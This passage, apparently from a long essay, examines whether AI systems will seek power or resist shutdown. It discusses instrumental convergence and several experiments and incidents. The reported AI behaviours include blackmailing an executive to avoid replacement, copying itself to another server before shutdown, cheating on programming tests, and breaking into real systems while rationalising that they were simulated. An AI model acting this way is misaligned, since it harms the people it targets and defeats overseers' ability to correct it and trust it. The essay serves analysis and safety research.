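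LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that a machine built solely to stop a dangerous AI would beat a general-purpose one with similar computing power. Zador's version of this second argument involved armed protector robots, which Russell called terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, who with LeCun helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, thought the disagreement might be partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* mostly sides with Russell and Bengio, but complains of confusion throughout the discussion and warns that it may disorient newcomers.

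The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the picture of intelligence behind the example. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she points out that a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't begin by trying to accumulate all the resources in the world. But that person also wants to keep their friends, stay out of prison and get home for dinner. In Russell's terms, *c* is very large for them. Mitchell's objection shows that instrumental convergence is much weaker in an agent with many goals that restrain one another. Whether future AIs will be like that depends on how people build them, so we can't work it out from the arithmetic.

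### Lem's grocery store

Stanisław Lem argued that invading Earth would never be worth the effort, comparing it to a superpower mobilising its armies to seize a grocery store. Bostrom, however, thinks that reaching other worlds could come to take very little effort. His example is the von Neumann probe, a spaceship that builds copies of itself from materials it finds along the way. A civilisation or a machine would have to build only one successful probe, so even resources it hardly needed would be worth collecting.

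A machine might find uses for far more resources than its goal seems to require. Bostrom imagines one whose goals concern only a small region of space. It could still use distant matter to build defences for that region, or computers to plan how to run it. Another machine has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring equipment to check the count, because each check would make it very slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking interfered with another of its goals.

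An AI on Earth wouldn't even need a probe, because its computers are already here, along with the power stations and factories that it would need to build more. It differs in this from Lem's invaders, who were foolish to cross space for supplies.

The remaining deterrent is a fight with the owners. This was Zador's point about retaliation, and Bostrom accepts a version of it. An agent without easy ways of acquiring resources, or with rivals as powerful as itself, may decide that expansion isn't worth the trouble. The machine's behaviour would then depend on how strong it was. While it needed people, it might cooperate with them, but Bostrom warns that it would turn on them if it came to expect more digits of pi without them. If he is right, years of good behaviour from a weak machine would be little evidence of how the same machine would behave once it was strong.

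### Who is projecting now?

The best-known example of a machine with a simple goal is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which destroys humanity to do so. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published by BuzzFeed News in December 2017, the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang says he thinks the people who fear such machines are describing themselves. He discusses a variant by the businessman Elon Musk in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields.

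Chiang argues that technology companies, like the AI people fear, pursue a single goal without caring about the damage. They grow as fast as they can, destroy their competitors and treat the rest of the world as "eggs to be broken". He thinks Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that is how they ran their own businesses, and he doesn't accuse them of pretending to be afraid. In his view, Silicon Valley has unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". Yudkowsky explains the magazine artist in a similar way. In both accounts, people imagine a strange mind by consulting their own desires and don't notice that they have done so.

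Alexander replied a few weeks later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He pointed out that the fear didn't come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford, and he and Yudkowsky had developed the idea before the technology industry took an interest. Alexander also thought such resemblances were too easy to find. He joked that star physicists, who draw money away from the arts, had naturally imagined black holes that suck up everything around them. As a psychiatrist, he was reluctant to tell patients that they were projecting, because a woman who says her husband hates their children may be right.

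His reply refutes the inference that the danger is unreal because the people who fear it resemble it. By the same standard, Pinker can't dismiss the danger by pointing out that the feared machine sounds like an alpha male. Showing that an illustrator was thinking about women also doesn't prove the science fiction critics' claim that machines will be strange.

But Alexander didn't defend the paperclip maximiser itself, and some of his readers complained about this. He said that he would respond when Chiang made an argument about AI rather than about the people who fear it. One reader thought Chiang had already made one when he wrote that superintelligence is too vague a notion to support any particular forecast. A superintelligence could as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems that nobody else understands. Another reader replied that a mathematician who cared only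 about theorems and had enough power would turn the atoms of your body into more brain for himself. This is instrumental convergence again, and it makes the mathematician more dangerous than Chiang supposed.

Chiang also finds it odd that a machine cleverer than any human can't step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea, as most adults have done. Bostrom would say that the machine can ask, but that it will judge the plan by how many strawberries it produces. An adult who has second thoughts usually cares about other things too. Chiang accuses the billionaires of projecting their ambition onto the machine, but he may be projecting a human conscience onto it by expecting it to share those other concerns.

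Still, he and Mitchell have noticed a real assumption. The orthogonality thesis allows an AI with a single unlimited goal, but it equally allows one with a hundred modest goals, or one that values moderation. Bostrom's maximisers are easy to reason about, so they are useful for showing that a dangerous machine needn't be malicious, but they are not a forecast of what goals a typical AI will have.

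### Pay, power and the off switch

People often predict that an AI will resent unpaid work, want to rule and resist being switched off. The argument treats these three predictions differently, although they sound like parts of the same story about a rebellious slave.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the prediction about unpaid work because it assumes humanlike vengefulness. A social alien might be capable of it. Bostrom lists resentment of free-riders, who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, among the motives that such a species could share with us. Nobody has given a similar reason to expect vengefulness from machines. An AI might still bargain for wages, because money buys computing power, but it would have no interest in punishing anyone for past unpaid work unless the punishment helped it get something later.

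Pinker and LeCun are right that a machine has no obvious reason to enjoy ruling. It might still seek power, as it might seek electricity, because power would help it achieve its goal. In that case, we should expect it to behave differently from a human despot. It wouldn't need anybody's admiration, and it would ignore people who had no effect on its goal, but it could still harm people whose land it wanted for data centres. An AI with a modest goal might not seek power at all, especially if other agents were strong enough that the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile.

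Resistance to being switched off is the best supported of the three. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* traces a humanlike drive to survive through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. Slate's *Robots Aren’t Out to Get You* rejects the idea that machines would want revenge or survival for its own sake, but still tells readers to be terrified. Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it.

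Hinton has also described a chatbot that copied itself to another server when researchers planned to replace it, and concluded that it really didn't want to be shut down. According to Quanta Magazine, transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research show that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost", given it an email explaining that the company was about to shut it down, and explained how it might copy itself. This makes the test poor evidence of a fear of death. The test does fit the instrumental explanation, because the chatbot could not achieve its goal after being shut down, but the researchers supplied both the goal and its urgency.

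The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo doubts that survival could ever be a mere subgoal. He thinks a thing cares about existing only if its existence is precarious, like a living cell's, and it has to keep rebuilding itself. He imagines a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't practise them, but which overheats when it does. Asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. Di Paolo may well be right about what it takes to care, but the robot in Russell's example presses the button without caring about anything in this sense.

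Bostrom predicts that a machine protecting its goals would behave differently from one that feared death as humans do. Software can copy itself exactly, so losing one copy needn't matter much, and keeping its goals is more important than keeping any particular computer. Such a machine might let its operators switch it off if another copy had the same goals, but resist an update that left it running and changed what it wanted. A human afraid of dying would probably resist the shutdown and accept the update.

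### Kasparov's mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a more technical-sounding prediction, that an AI will carry on blindly with its task until it wipes out humanity, without ever knowing that people wanted something else. They share its conclusion but object that it treats an AI like a runaway lawnmower. They argue that a machine good enough at prediction to overpower humanity would understand what its operators had meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care. They call the mistake of seeing AI as a blind machine "mechanomorphism", and their main example is Garry Kasparov.

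In 1989 an interviewer asked Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world chess champion. Programs had already beaten two leading grandmasters, but Kasparov called the idea ridiculous. He said a machine would always remain a tool, and asked whether anyone could imagine one writing poetry or conducting the interview. In 1996 Deep Blue astonished him with a pawn sacrifice, because he had believed that computers couldn't see the long-term consequences of such a move. He recovered to win the match, noticing that the program drifted whenever it had no concrete target. He thought this weakness gave him a few more years, but Deep Blue beat him in their next match, in 1997.

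Yudkowsky and Soares think that Kasparov pictured the computer as a human player without imagination, left with only the parts of human chess that feel mechanical. They compare this to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it contains no blood. *Star Trek* made the same assumption in a 1966 episode where the logical Mr Spock loses a game of three-dimensional chess to Captain Kirk and complains that Kirk's inspired play is illogical. Deep Blue looked for moves that led to good positions, including some that humans find inspired, without sorting moves into logical and inspired ones.

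Their explanation for the mistake is more speculative. Human brains process animals and objects separately, and brain damage can impair recognition of either one while sparing the other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this leads people to divide the world into humanlike minds and mindless things. But Kasparov had played many computers, and he may simply have expected future programs to share their weaknesses. He was also right that intuition helps. Modern programs such as Stockfish include a neural network that evaluates positions without searching through future moves, and they play worse without it.

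The Kasparov story is about ability, but people can make a similar mistake about motives. Someone might argue that a machine won't protect itself because it has no survival instinct. This assumes that a behaviour must disappear when its human cause is absent, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion without any desire to win.

On the other hand, Deep Blue could win only while it was running, and it never did anything to stop its operators from turning it off. Mitchell makes a similar point about Sora, a video generator that nobody expects to hoard resources to finish a clip. A machine with a goal will resist being switched off only if it knows that this can happen and is able to do something about it. Deep Blue evaluated only chess moves. An AI agent that can read its operators' email and run commands on their computers has far more options.

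## What AI systems trained on human writing show

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for *The New York Times*, that it was in love with him. Roose had been testing it for about two hours and had asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's idea of the side of the personality that people hide. The chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it wanted to be alive, then repeatedly told Roose that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited how long people could talk to it in one session.

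The giant insect's desire for a woman needed explaining because nothing in its ancestry could have produced it. Bing had no ancestry at all, but the chatbot's words came from a language model that had learned to predict text mostly by people, who have written many love letters and many stories about computers that fall in love or want to live. Asking such a system about its secret self sets up a scene that those stories continue in a few well-known ways.

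The model may have picked up something like human desire from human writing, or it may only have produced the lines a lovesick computer would speak. Roose's transcript is consistent with both explanations. In 2001, Yudkowsky mentioned in a footnote that a machine might copy human reactions from human literature. Whether this happens is the main question for language models, and researchers have tried to answer it by examining the models' internals and changing their training data.

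### Emotions inside a language model

To predict what people will write next, a language model often needs some grasp of how they feel, since an angry customer and a contented one write different letters. A developer then trains the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a novelist and the assistant to one of the novel's characters. They expected the model to fill gaps in its training with what it had learned about people, because no developer can specify what the assistant should do in every situation.

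Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the activity in the model's network as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. Subtracting the average across all the emotions left a pattern characteristic of each one, such as desperation. Researchers can measure how strongly such a pattern, called a vector, is present at any word the model reads or writes.

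The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers varied only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the emotional response inside the model changed.

Researchers can also steer the model, which means adding a vector to the network's activity, and see what it does differently. Sofroniew and colleagues tried this in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant at a company reads that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials. Steering it slightly towards desperation raised this to 72 percent, and steering it equally strongly towards calm reduced it to zero.

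Sadness and happiness both reduced blackmail, so bad moods didn't always make the model behave worse. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage, much as a furious person might. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail, and the model showed fewer signs of moral doubt.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. As they moved from suppressing desperation to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one of these runs, the model cheated while writing calmly and methodically. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only reproduce the expression of emotion, because the model's behaviour changed even though its writing showed no desperation.

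But the desperation need not be the model's own. The same vectors are active when the model processes text about a user's feelings or a fictional character's, and Sofroniew and colleagues found none that were specific to the assistant. They also found no lasting mood. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, although the model can retrieve an emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant again. The researchers call what they found "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

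The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even this phrase is too strong. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they require an emotion to reorganise how the system processes everything else, and to keep doing so for a while. They don't require a face, a racing heart or conscious feeling. They point out that a crowd can be afraid without having a single body, in the sense that its attention narrows and its decisions speed up. In Claude, they argue, an emotion vector influences the next word just as any other feature of the context would, and every step of the computation has the same fixed structure whether the model is calm or desperate.

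Goldenberg and Gross also find the vectors suspiciously consistent. Brain imaging hasn't found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, since fear looks different from one person and occasion to another. A stable fear vector therefore looks to them more like knowledge of what the word "fear" means. This objection is weaker, because Sofroniew and colleagues got each vector by averaging over many stories, which brings out what the cases have in common and would hide much of the variation that Goldenberg and Gross expect. Their demand for a lasting change in processing is the better test. The steering experiments don't meet it, because they measured what the model wrote and did.

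### What a model prefers

Bing's declaration of love was a single statement made under unusual pressure. A preference that shows up across thousands of questions would be better evidence of a motive. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players.

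Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The emotion vectors predicted these scores fairly well. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points. In chess, a player who gains that many points on an evenly matched opponent can expect to win about three games in four.

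These preferences resemble a conscientious employee's more than a pulp monster's, which is unsurprising, since Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and honest. More surprisingly, when the researchers asked the model the same questions before it was trained as an assistant, its preferences were already highly correlated with the later ones. The main exception was harmful and unsafe tasks, which the finished model consistently ranked lower. The rest of the ranking seems to have come largely from human text.

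The assistant training also changed the emotional tone of the answers. It increased activity in vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and reduced it in "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user asked the model how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop offering it, the version from before this training replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The trained version wrote that if it had anything like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

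Giving an answer like that is very different from resisting. In the preference test, too, the model only picked a letter, and its choice had no consequences. A person may sincerely prefer volunteering to watching television and still watch television every evening. Researchers would have to test whether a model gives up anything to satisfy its stated preferences to find out whether they work as goals.

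### The assistant as a character

The helpful assistant is one of many characters that a language model can write. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that this default persona corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, which also seems to encode the stock characters that the assistant is based on. Users can deliberately prompt a model away from this persona, and it may also drift away during certain ordinary conversations. Bing may have drifted in a similar way during its long talk with Roose, although the research wasn't about Bing.

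If an assistant is built out of characters from human writing, stories about machines could affect how it behaves. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers choose training text with more examples of people coping well with adversity, and they say examples about AI characters might have a stronger effect. They didn't test this.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and varied how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45 to 9 percent. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

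The models were small by current standards, and the added documents were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm real fiction such as *The Terminator* has done. Even so, it complicates Yudkowsky's rule against treating fiction as evidence. Unlike aliens, AI models learn from human writing, so training them on enough stories about angry robots may make a real one slightly more likely.

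### Recklessness or rage?

A system's behaviour over many hours on real computers is better evidence of its motives than its answers to a questionnaire. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to extract a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

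Some of the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic at first saw the intrusions mainly as operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way so that they could continue.

The bias was clearest in Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident. Investigators showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without the history, and the copies classified 79 percent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only about 1 percent of its actions. The investigators also replayed a decision with stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model's output stated that the target might be real rose from about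 11 to 88 percent, but the model still went ahead in a little under half of them, about as often as before.

When the investigators added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by that route, although in 22 percent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was dealing with a real company but assumed that it had permission. A note from the operator saying that access was prohibited stopped it completely. We might expect the opposite from a model that was angry or enjoyed the attack, with the model taking some interest in the victim and continuing when it no longer had to.

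Two of the models were willing to give up the whole task. Investigators replayed the moment when an internal research model's original target had shut down and offered the model an approved way to quit. It always quit within four turns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit during the actual incident, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the session ended.

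Mythos 5 briefly looked for money to pay for something its plan required. Bostrom predicted this kind of instrumental goal for almost any agent, so it need not reflect a human motive. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. On this evidence, they resemble Yudkowsky's imaginary traffic controller, which runs over pedestrians without any hostility toward them.

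Their reasoning was more human than their goals. Mythos 5 behaved as people often do when they have committed themselves to a bad plan. It was most willing to admit that it might do real harm shortly after settling on its plan, and admitted this less and less as it went on. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when investigators described their question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent otherwise). A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder had just arrived, but 40 percent of the time when three turns had passed.

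This doesn't show that the model learned the habit from people, but Anthropic couldn't find a root cause in its training either. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared while models were being rewarded for completing tasks, but didn't become more common as that training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have caused the habit. More training in respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible, did reduce it. On a scale where 10 is the most biased, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the final model. Rewarding a model for cheating can still make it more dangerous. In a simulated test based on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's ordinary models attacked, while one deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked in 38 percent of runs.

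Systems trained without human writing also find ways to earn rewards without doing the intended task. In an experiment published in 1998, a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It received rewards for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Anthropic's investigators used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words and looked for hidden doubts and rationalisation, but they report no measurements of the emotion vectors. In several of the incidents, the model faced a task that had become impossible. Sofroniew and colleagues found that desperation increased cheating in this situation, sometimes without any sign in the text. A representation of desperation learned from human stories may have contributed to the recklessness. Researchers could check by measuring that representation in the recordings of the incidents, then replaying the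 incidents with the model steered towards calm.

The company was also judging its own products, though it has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access for an independent investigation. The company's assessment leaves out a separate case from July 2026. According to the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, AI agents in a routine test took sustained action against real people and organisations.

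Anthropic's own findings complicate the hope that training on human text will give a model a conscience. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would not be okay against a real target, then decided that the target was probably simulated. In the replays, stronger evidence of a real target made the model somewhat more likely to admit that it might affect real people or systems, but didn't significantly change what it did. Bostrom had argued that a machine might hold true moral beliefs without being moved by them. Mythos 5 doesn't quite fit that description, because an unambiguous statement did stop it. Its behavior may have been an example of the momentum that Anthropic found, in which a model keeps doing what it was already doing.

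### Quintin Pope and the space of possible minds

Quintin Pope, a researcher who studies how language models learn, objected in 2023 to Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds with humans in one small corner. In his view, we can learn very little from the size of the space, because engineers don't pick a mind from it at random. They use particular training methods and data, and most of the data comes from people. Similarly, the fact that nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish doesn't mean we should expect a novelist to write gibberish.

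Bostrom reasoned that a machine need not have evolved, and so need not have the motives that evolution gave us. Pope can accept this and still object that a machine may acquire those motives by learning from creatures that did evolve. A language model could then be more like us than any alien, whereas Bostrom ranked aliens as closer to us than machines.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu criticize a different comparison, between AI training and evolution. They argue that natural selection could shape the brain only through the genes, whereas training adjusts the whole neural network. They conclude that developers should have more control over an AI's goals than evolution had over ours. But a fairly simple rule, not the developers, makes those adjustments to improve a score, and the bicycle program shows what can happen when the score is slightly wrong.

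Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument from human data by saying that predicting people isn't the same as being like them. An actor can play a drunk convincingly while sober. They argue that a language model has to predict saints and swindlers equally well and can't share all their motives at once, so its skill at predicting them must be separate from whatever goals it has. They add in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI can overcome obstacles and pursue an outcome tenaciously without feeling any drive or wanting what humans want.

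The emotion research gives this reply some support, since Claude uses the same vectors for everybody's feelings and has no set that is clearly its own. But an actor has a life apart from the role, and nobody has found a comparable separate self in a language model. When the model works as an agent, it plays the assistant, and in the blackmail experiment the character's desperation changed what the system did. A system playing a character can therefore be dangerous whether or not it feels the character's emotions.

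Yudkowsky's theory that we predict an angry man by producing a faint version of his anger in our own brains can also be used to argue against him. If training has led language models to predict humans the same way, then doing so would make them somewhat like humans. His answer is that biologists learned to predict natural selection without coming to resemble it. Whether a language model predicts humans by becoming somewhat like them depends on its internal workings, and general arguments about prediction can't settle it.

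A humanlike machine wouldn't necessarily be safe. Many people are selfish, and a person with far more power than everyone else would be alarming even if all their motives were familiar.

### Carlsmith's bears

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He describes feeling some sympathy when Bing's chatbot said "I want to be alive", then reminding himself that it wasn't like a human. He thinks the reminder was correct but that people stop there too soon, because something unlike a person may also be unlike familiar machines such as calculators. He suspects that people who call a chatbot "just" software or "just" statistics are expressing boredom more than knowledge.

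Carlsmith's main comparison is with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell filmed and petted the bears and often spoke of his love for them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site thought Treadwell had acted as though the bears were people in costumes. Yudkowsky calls this kind of imagined creature a human in a funny suit, and Carlsmith agrees that neither aliens nor AIs will be like that. He expects AIs to be strange minds in human costumes. Developers train them to seem human, and the AIs may have their own reasons to seem more human than they are.

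Carlsmith also thinks the comparison with bears fails, because an advanced AI will understand us very well. It may have excellent manners and a sense of humour. Pope could then be right about nearly everything people notice in a conversation with it, while Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what it would do once it no longer needed anybody's approval. Whether an AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether it can suffer. Carlsmith adds that an AI capable of killing people might also be conscious, and he objects to the habit of picturing such a machine as an empty factory.

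His view is harder to test than the other two, since a mind that is neither human nor mechanical could do almost anything. But he does argue that a system's friendly conversation is weak evidence of how it would behave in situations it wasn't trained for, because developers train it to converse that way.

### Observations that would favour each side

Pope's case would be stronger if changing the human writing in a model's training reliably changed its motives, and if those motives survived as developers added more training on tasks. Tice and colleagues have produced some evidence, in small models, that changing the writing changes the motives. Claude's preferences were similar before and after its assistant training, which is some evidence that motives survive, though it covers only answers to questions.

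Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would gain support if the human preferences faded as rewards for completing tasks took up more of the training, if a model pursued the same odd aim whichever character it was playing, or if a model were kind only where it expected somebody to check. Mythos 5 was franker in private, which is a small sign that being observed affects what a model says, but it didn't reveal a second set of goals.

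Bostrom's contrast between two kinds of self-preservation suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could give a model the means to interfere with its operators, then tell it that they were about to either shut it down or retrain it to want something else. They would have to leave out the instruction to achieve a goal at all costs, which testers gave to the chatbot that Geoffrey Hinton described. If the model resisted only the shutdown, that would suggest it had absorbed the human fear of death. If it resisted only the retraining, that would suggest it was protecting a goal of its own. If it resisted neither, the result would support Pinker and LeCun.
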